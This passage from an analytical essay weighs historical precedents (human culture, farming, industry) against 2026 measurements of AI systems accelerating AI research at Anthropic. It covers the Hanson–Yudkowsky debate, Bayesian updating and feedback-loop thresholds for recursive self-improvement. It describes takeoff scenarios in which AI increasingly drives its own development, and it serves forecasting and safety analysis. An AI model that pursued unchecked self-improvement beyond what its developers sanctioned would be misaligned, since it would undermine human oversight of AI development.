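Popper also allowed for the defence from causes. In a passage quoted by *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says his argument lets people test social theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. So a defender should state the mechanism in the same form as the law about threads. One version is that a search process accelerates whenever each improvement speeds up the search by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one.

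This law is almost certainly true, because it is little more than arithmetic, but it is hard to tell whether AI meets its condition. Suppose that an AI can rewrite itself, that each improvement makes it 10% faster, and that the first takes a year. If each improvement is also 5% harder to find than the last, each takes 1.05/1.10, or about 95%, as long as the one before. This leads to an explosion, in which infinitely many improvements would fit into 22 years if physical limits did not intervene. If each improvement is instead 15% harder to find, each takes about 5% longer than the one before. The fiftieth then takes almost nine years, and there is no explosion even though the AI can still rewrite itself.

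In Yudkowsky's account, an intelligence explosion requires an AI that can redesign the part of itself that does the searching, and that is good enough at this for the improvements to keep coming. Engineers could check the first condition by looking at how the system works. Nobody knows how to check the second in advance, and we can't learn from the history of life how good the AI would need to be, because no earlier optimizer redesigned itself in this way.

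The debate in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume includes one case that seems to meet the first condition but does not. In 1962, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, and in 1968 it gave a famous demonstration to a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asks why a small team of AIs should do better than Engelbart's. Yudkowsky attributed the difference mainly to how quickly a group's output becomes part of what produces the next output. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains. This explanation follows from what Yudkowsky had written five months earlier, so it was not an excuse invented for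 a failed case.

### Hanson's test of the meta-level theory

In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson tests Yudkowsky's explanation with the ranking Yudkowsky drew from it, which puts new optimizers first, improvements to them second and object-level inventions last. If the ranking is right, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should have caused those two later speed-ups.

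Hanson wrote in this post that the three speed-ups seem to be of similar magnitude, but he gave no figures. Figures from his other work allow a rough comparison. The figure for human culture is the least reliable because it compares the growth of human populations with the growth of animal brains.

| Event | Meta-level cause, on Hanson's reading | Predicted speed-up | Hanson's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
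| Humans | Culture, a new optimizer | By far the largest | About 136-fold |
| Farming | Writing, an improvement | Much smaller | About 250-fold |
| Industry | Science, an improvement | Much smaller | About 60-fold |

Human culture should be far ahead, but it comes second. Hanson also doubts that writing and science caused the other two speed-ups. He thinks people took up farming once they had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He admits he does not know enough about the first humans to comment on them. He concludes that the ability to change one's own design is different from the wisdom to change it usefully, so an AI gaining that ability might not be a very dramatic event.

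The fossil record, where Hanson found human culture hard to notice, is poor evidence for either side. His readers were right that human artefacts stand out where they occur, but humans have existed for only about 0.05% of the time since the first cells, so any trace of them must lie in a very thin layer. How noticeable something is in rock depends on how much of it there was and how well it lasted, and we can't infer from either how quickly new designs were appearing.

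Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his essay, and that it had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. In *Life's Story Continues*, he denies that an innovation's effect is proportional to how "meta" it is, and says that some object-level innovations are huge. He adds that meta-level changes are rare, since evolution cannot plan ahead and keeps a change only if it helps the organisms that carry it within a generation or two. He thinks little happened on the meta level between the first sexual animals and humans, so most of the historical record reflects other causes.

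He also used his example of the more efficient wolves to object that population is a poor measure of how fast a search is going. Biologists had similar trouble trying to measure evolutionary progress. Nobody has a good way to say, for example, whether a frog is more advanced than a liver fluke. George Williams pointed out in 1966 that the "simple" fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than the frog. It swims, burrows into a snail, reproduces there in two different forms, leaves to settle on a blade of grass, and becomes an adult inside a sheep.

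These replies are reasonable, but each one makes the theory harder to test. If object-level inventions can have effects of any size, and growth does not track the speed of the search, then Hanson's figures are not evidence for or against the theory, so a supporter who accepts the replies has to stop citing past speed-ups in its favour. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect his ideas to. Yudkowsky answered that the need for such data depends on how much weight one puts on the ideas, because a rough question about AI needs a less exact fit than a forecast of the next doubling time. Hanson granted that meta-level innovations may well be larger than others on average.

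In one place, Yudkowsky comes close to predicting the size of an effect. He guesses that if beneficial mutations vary in a certain way, the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of the population, up to a maximum. A species that grew from 10,000 to a million animals would then evolve only 1.5 times as fast. He says this is an estimate by eye, but one that researchers could test in a laboratory. Such a prediction could be shown to be wrong, so it is more useful than a ranking of innovations that allows any exception.

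### Pope's explanation of the human case

Quintin Pope accepts that human progress far outpaced biological evolution, but argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the cause does not apply to AI. In other animals, he argues, learning within a lifetime is enormously powerful, but nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and they change very slowly.

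Human culture saved some of those results, which is where Pope's estimate of a 100,000-fold gain comes from. Pope thinks brains had been improving gradually all along, and that the improvement mattered much more once it could accumulate. The gain did not require brains to become much better at the moment culture began saving results.

AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large model and keep the result. They don't create millions of small learners, let each one learn for a billion steps, delete them all and then make one small change to the design. Researchers have tried methods with an inner learner and an outer one, but on a very different scale. One of these, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner loop as in the outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation.

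Developers do discard some computation when they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so there is little to recover. If each model uses four times as much, for example, all the earlier models together used a third as much as the newest one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Reusing all of that computation would be a modest gain compared with the effect of culture.

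A closer parallel may exist outside training. A language model can pick up a new fact or method during a conversation, but it usually loses it afterwards unless someone saves it and trains a later model on it. Pope agrees that AIs improving their own training data would resemble human culture more than his other route to fast progress. He expects a smaller jump, though, because he sees no comparable amount of learning going to waste, and because an AI would still have to run experiments to learn about a new field. Nobody has measured how much useful learning AI systems lose in this way, so this part of his argument is less secure than the part about training.

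The strongest objection, from a reader of Pope's post, is that humans have had at least two great leaps. Culture may explain the first, but people had been passing on knowledge for a very long time before farming and industry. Something else must have caused the later speed-ups, and it might also apply to AI. One candidate is population size, since invention in Kremer's model depends on the number of people, and AI systems are easy to copy.

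Pope thinks AI systems that do AI research could produce a fast takeoff, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. But he argues that this would be a new process, and that its speed should be estimated from evidence about AI. If we understand why humans took off, and the cause is absent from AI development, then human evolution is not evidence about AI, even as an illustration.

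That conclusion depends on having found the right cause. Yudkowsky stresses that people could not redesign their own brains, and infers that removing that limit should make progress much faster. Pope stresses that animals could not pass on what they learned, a limit that AI developers never had. Both explanations fit the human case, and there is no second species with language to compare them on. Knowing the right mechanism would make up for having few cases, but identifying it requires comparing cases.

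### Predicting the size of a speed-up

One way to judge a causal explanation is to ask whether someone could have used it to predict the size of each past speed-up from information available beforehand. Fermi's explanation allowed this kind of prediction. He named the layer at which the reaction would begin to sustain itself, and he would have been wrong if it had started at layer 40 or not at all.

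Yudkowsky's explanation does not yet make up for having few cases. It implies that a meta-level change should make a search faster, other things being equal, but not how much faster sex, writing or science should have made it. It is also compatible with an object-level invention such as farming having an enormous effect. We can use it to classify each event once we know what happened, but we could have done the same if the speed-ups had been ten times larger or smaller.

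Pope's explanation does better because it gives a number. His 100,000-fold gain is far larger than the 136-fold speed-up in Hanson's figures, but this does not refute him, because his number measures knowledge and Hanson's measures brains and population. Pope's result depends heavily on the share of learning that culture keeps, which he assumed. If that share were one part in 9 million instead of one in 10,000, his calculation would give almost exactly 136. To make it a real prediction, someone would have to estimate the share independently, perhaps by studying how much people learn from their elders, before comparing the result with any growth figures. His explanation also gives no number for farming or industry.

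Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2013. He wanted each side to write down its assumed returns on better, faster and more numerous minds as explicit curves, and to say which curves the historical record rules out. A forecaster could fit such a curve to chess programs and computer chips, then use it to predict the effect of an event not used in the fitting. If that event were farming, the prediction would have to be near 250-fold.

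## How much weight to give the precedents in a takeoff forecast

Nobody has yet fitted curves of that kind, so a forecaster has to decide how much a handful of old transitions should change a belief about AI. By Bayes's theorem, the updated odds that the law is true are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the law is true than if it is false. Nearly all the disagreement is about which numbers to use.

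### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster gives a law of accelerating optimizers a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then sees a list of five transitions in which each gap is shorter than the one before. If such a list is certain under the law but has a 1 in 24 chance when events occur at random times, the likelihood ratio is 24. Her odds become 24 to 9, which is a probability of 73%.

That calculation assumes someone fixed the list before looking at the dates. If the list-maker was free to choose the events, a shrinking list might be 60% likely even without the law. With the law it might be 90% likely, since some choices would still break the pattern. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and her belief rises to only 14%. These percentages are illustrative, but the two calculations use the same events and dates and differ only in her assumptions about how the list was made.

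| Belief before seeing the list | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 14% | 36% | 73% |
| 30% | 39% | 68% | 91% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% | 96% |

A likelihood ratio of 1.5 changes people's estimates only slightly. A believer who starts at 50% moves to 60%, and a doubter who starts at 1% moves to about 1.5%, so both can take the history into account and still disagree widely.

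The most important input is the chance of seeing a list of shrinking gaps if there is no law. If the chance with the law is 90% and the chance without it is 10%, belief in the law rises from 10% to 50%. If the chance without the law is 30%, belief rises to 25%, and if it is 90%, belief stays at 10%. A logarithmic timeline produces shrinking gaps almost automatically, so it puts the chance without the law near the top of this range. The chance with the law matters less here. Lowering it from 90% to 70%, while keeping the chance without the law at 60%, reduces belief only from about 14% to 12%.

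By the same numbers, a list whose gaps don't shrink has a 10% chance of turning up if the law is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so it should lower belief in the law from 10% to under 3%. If the law strictly required shrinking gaps, one properly chosen list that broke the pattern would refute it. A forecaster who would have explained away Hanson's fossil events, where the second gap is more than five times the first, would not be justified in updating much on a list that fits.

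Another problem with the 73% is that it compares the law only with chance, when the speed-ups could also be a real trend that no law extends to AI. Suppose she gives the law 10%, a real trend without a law 20%, and no trend 70%. Suppose also that a shrinking list is certain in the first two cases and has a 1 in 24 chance in the third. After seeing a shrinking list that someone fixed in advance, she should give the law 30%, the trend without a law 61%, and no trend 9%. The list makes chance unlikely, but it doesn't favor the law over the trend without a law, because a shrinking list was certain under both.

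### From the law to the forecast

The forecaster still has to convert her belief in the law into a probability of a large speed-up from AI. Suppose she thinks a large speed-up is 90% likely if the law holds and 30% likely if it doesn't. With belief in the law at 10%, her overall probability of a large speed-up is 36%. If the history of optimizers raised her belief in the law to 73%, that probability would rise to 74%. On the weaker and more realistic reading of the list, the history raises her belief only to 14%, which increases the probability of a large speed-up by about three percentage points, to 39%.

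The precedents are better evidence on whether a large speed-up is possible. Hanson estimates that farming and industry each made the economy grow tens or hundreds of times faster. Anyone who thinks growth is fixed at 2% or 3% a year has to explain why it changed before. This argument doesn't depend on a law or a trend, or on any of the biological events on the list. But it shows only that an economy's growth rate can change, and AI might still not change ours.

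To estimate how likely a new optimizer is to cause a speed-up, a forecaster needs to count the cases in which one arrived and little happened. Nobody has a full list of these. Counting the known ones puts the share of arrivals followed by a speed-up anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on the definitions, so the precedents should carry almost no weight in this estimate.

Two measured jumps are enough evidence not to rule out a hundredfold speed-up, but the 80% prediction interval from them runs from under 3-fold to over 5,000-fold. The timing is even less certain, because it depends almost entirely on how long the forecaster assumes a growth mode lasts. The precedents therefore help set the outer limits of a forecast but barely help in choosing a value within them.

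### Three arguments from the same events

Defenders often support the law with a list of milestones, a curve of economic growth and an explanation of why better optimizers speed things up. These count as three separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If they were, and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and a belief of 10% would rise to 75%. If the second and third added no information to the first, the ratio would stay at 3 and the belief would rise to 25%.

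These precedents are much closer to repeating each other than to being independent evidence. Writing and science on the milestone list fall near farming and industry on the growth curve, and the same few thousand years contain both the shortest gaps between milestones and the largest measured jumps in growth. Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve also describe largely the same record, so using both adds little to using one. Yudkowsky's explanation overlaps with the milestone list too, because his evidence that better minds do not quickly become harder to find comes from human evolution.

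A forecaster can check whether the arguments overlap by considering them one at a time. Once she knows that growth jumped with farming and again with industry, she already expects a list of great events to end with short gaps, whether or not there is a law. The list is then nearly as probable with a law as without one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The explanation deserves separate credit only where its support comes from elsewhere, such as chess programs, computer chips or AI research itself.

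### What researchers measured in 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so researchers can measure some of the feedback directly. The most explicit attempt is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), led by Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The paper examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

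The model describes a feedback loop. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less training computation, which makes it possible to build a more capable AI model, which helps people find better algorithms. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add about 4.5 points to the index. The model also assumes, based on past growth rates, that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. So the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

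Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point actually raises engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Multiplying the strengths of the links in the loop then gives about 0.56, and anything below 1 means that growth would slow down without more people or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain from each point has been rising.

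The result is sensitive to its inputs. The calculation uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but the paper also lists a tenfold estimate. Changing that input alone would raise the product from 0.56 to about 1.2, above the threshold of 1. If engineers were twice as productive rather than four times, the original product would fall to 0.28. The published measurements are therefore consistent with a product above or below 1, although the main estimate is below 1.

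Anthropic has set a different threshold for itself. Under its safety policy, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. In September it published a new index of its own work, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. According to the index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but was not fully autonomous in any area.

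METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training computation had not caused the change, because the amount used had not started growing faster. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

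METR also reviewed Anthropic's August claim in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. The confidence interval for the measured speeds includes values above and below two, so it is consistent with both her view and a slightly slower pace.

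Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

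The warning about double counting also applies to the many commentators who then wrote about the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra draws a similar conclusion about superintelligence, provided the acceleration compounds. Their agreement isn't independent evidence, because both are extrapolating from the same investigation of one company.

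### Why a doubling does not settle the matter

A feedback loop well below the threshold for an explosion can still double the pace of progress. If each improvement eventually leads to half as much further improvement, one unit of progress brings another 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which adds up to one extra unit. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, this is a reaction that multiplies what people put in and dies away when they stop. To distinguish this from an explosion, researchers need to know whether the pace keeps rising, which a single doubling in one year can't show.

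Self-reported productivity weakly suggests the opposite. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By the standard of Cunningham and colleagues, a doubling of research effort would meet the condition if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than the earlier one. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people who finish their own tasks faster do not necessarily make discoveries faster.

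Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains part of the gap between 12-fold productivity and a twofold pace. AI helps with research work but does not directly supply more chips or data, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. Linch concludes that AI must be speeding up research work by far more than double. That is probably right, but it also means that a very large gain in productivity has produced a much smaller gain in progress. Forecasters can therefore cite the productivity figure as evidence for an explosion or the pace figure as evidence for diminishing returns.

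METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record. This looks like the kind of acceleration that the precedents suggest, but by May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) said in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

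A longer horizon need not mean a stronger feedback loop either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. The horizon would become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kind of tasks METR uses, but the model could still be bad at learning from few examples or having new ideas. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI research is feeding on itself should give more weight to measurements of research output than to the horizon.

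### How recent models treat history

The precedents have almost no role in the new models. Cunningham and colleagues say the effects of rapid self-improvement could be comparable in scale to the Enlightenment, and they cite Hanson's article on the economics of the singularity. But they don't use any past transition in their threshold or their estimate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop with three quantities: how much a more capable AI helps research, how quickly further improvements become harder, and how long an improvement takes to make research better. Researchers would estimate all three from AI development.

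*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions Kremer's study of population only as an example of equations that produce hyperbolic growth, not as evidence about AI. Its own argument concerns the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, as they would if each took half as long as the last. If every round takes at least six months, this can't happen however large the improvement per round, even if capability squares each time.

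The hyperbolic curves that von Foerster and Roodman fitted have no generation time, so they treat feedback as instant. This matters little when a curve covers 12,000 years, but it matters more when the curve predicts enormous changes within months, because training a model takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* presents it as plausible that growth would speed up while the generation time fell, then settle at a much faster rate, and finally level off.

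The middle of that story resembles one of Hanson's growth modes replacing another. But the size of the jump now depends on how much less time it could take to train and test a model, which engineers can study. If each round takes six months today and can never take less than a week, and each brings the same proportional gain, growth could become about 26 times as fast. We can't learn this minimum time from the history of farming or industry, so a single measurement from an AI company would be more useful here than the whole list of optimizers.

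### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. The table of updates shows how much a low starting probability matters, since even a likelihood ratio of 24 raises a 1% belief in the law to only 20%.

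Much of his argument is that progress gets harder after the first successes because good ideas become harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in vastly more labour and money to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Physical limits, such as the heat a circuit can stand and the size of an atom, eventually make progress harder still.

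Thorstad also criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring too much from Alan Turing, who was somewhat better than other people at design and helped create the computer. A small difference in ability led to a large result at that point, but one case cannot show that the same will hold after many rounds of improvement. This objection applies equally to the precedents, since farming and industry are two more points where growth sped up.

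He argues that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. METR's investigators did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but this seems to be only weak evidence against him, because a twofold speed-up is a weak test. With a tenth of the work stuck at its old pace, doubling the overall pace requires the rest to go only 2.25 times as fast. An eightfold speed-up would require the rest to go 36 times as fast, so a bottleneck that researchers hardly notice today could become the main constraint later.

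He is less convincing on how intelligence grows. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought at most linear gains in performance, as Yudkowsky noted of chess ratings. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress in chess counts as linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

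Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about AI and economic growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. The precedents are mostly relevant to these claims. Someone could accept his whole argument against runaway intelligence and still think that AI could make the economy grow ten times as fast.

### When measurements make precedents irrelevant

A forecaster who combines two estimates of the same quantity should weight each by how precise it is. Suppose she could somehow turn the precedents into an estimate of the strength of the AI feedback loop and got 1.5, give or take 1, while direct measurement gave 0.6, give or take 0.2. The standard rule is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its error, so the direct measurement gets 25 times the weight of the precedents. The combined estimate is 0.63, only 0.03 higher than the direct measurement alone.

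Distant history hardly matters when the direct measurement is good. If the direct estimate could easily be off by 0.5, which is closer to the situation in late 2026, combining it with the precedents would give 0.78. Even then, it is usually better to measure again. Another year of data from Anthropic, or the same data from OpenAI, would reduce the error, whereas there will never be a third transition between farming and the present.

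Even precise measurements of past progress don't help a forecast if the research process is about to change. Suppose that people still do a tenth of AI research and that AI cannot speed up their part. The overall pace can then never exceed ten times the old one. Once AI takes over that last tenth, the limit disappears, and earlier measurements could not have shown how fast research would go afterwards. In August 2026, people at Anthropic still supervised even the work that Claude led, so every measurement so far describes research that involves people.

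*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion from its equations. Whether growth explodes depends on returns over its whole course, so returns measured over a short stretch cannot confirm or rule out an explosion. They are still evidence for one if they are above the threshold and against one if they are below it.

A change of regime can also begin before outsiders have the data to notice it. The speed-up METR found came from models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months and not released. Someone who followed only public models would have missed part of the evidence.

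The precedents should get more weight in a forecast the more likely it is that today's measurements will stop applying. A forecaster might give a hundredfold speed-up a 1% chance if the current process continues, and a 30% chance if something fundamental changes, partly because of the precedents of farming and industry. If she puts the chance of such a change at 5% for next year, the overall probability of a speed-up is about 2.5%. If she puts it at 50% for the next twenty years, the overall probability is about 16%. The 30% estimate, and therefore the precedents behind it, affects the twenty-year forecast much more.

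### The case for a larger weight and for almost none

The best argument for taking the precedents seriously is that they already include most of the obstacles sceptics list. Ideas were getting harder to find over the last 10,000 years too, and farmers and factory owners ran short of land, fuel and skill. Growth still sped up enormously, which Kremer attributes to the rising number of inventors. AI developers can add researchers by copying a program, which is far quicker than raising children. The direct evidence, by contrast, covers one company over about a year, and that company redacted much of it. A careful analyst in 1700 who relied only on recent measurements would have forecast centuries of slow growth.

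The argument from past transitions is a persuasive reason not to rule out a very large speed-up, but a less persuasive reason to expect one, because it relies on two jumps that people noticed because they were large. It also relies on Kremer's mechanism, which the growth record alone cannot confirm. Copies of one AI model may also all produce the same ideas, in which case a million copies would add much less than a million people did.

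The argument for giving the precedents almost no weight is that the law adds very little to a forecast. The law applies only if improvements speed up the search faster than they become harder to find. A forecaster who has measured whether AI meets this condition can predict what will happen without referring to sex, brains or science. If she hasn't measured it, she doesn't know whether the law applies, and she can't learn this from the past cases.

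This second argument is the stronger one for a forecast of the next few years, when researchers can keep measuring the loop and correcting their estimates. The precedents still count in a forecast that reaches decades ahead, because the forecaster has to allow for changes that no one can yet measure. But she takes only a wide range of possible speeds from history, and she would get much the same range from farming and industry alone, without a list of optimizers.
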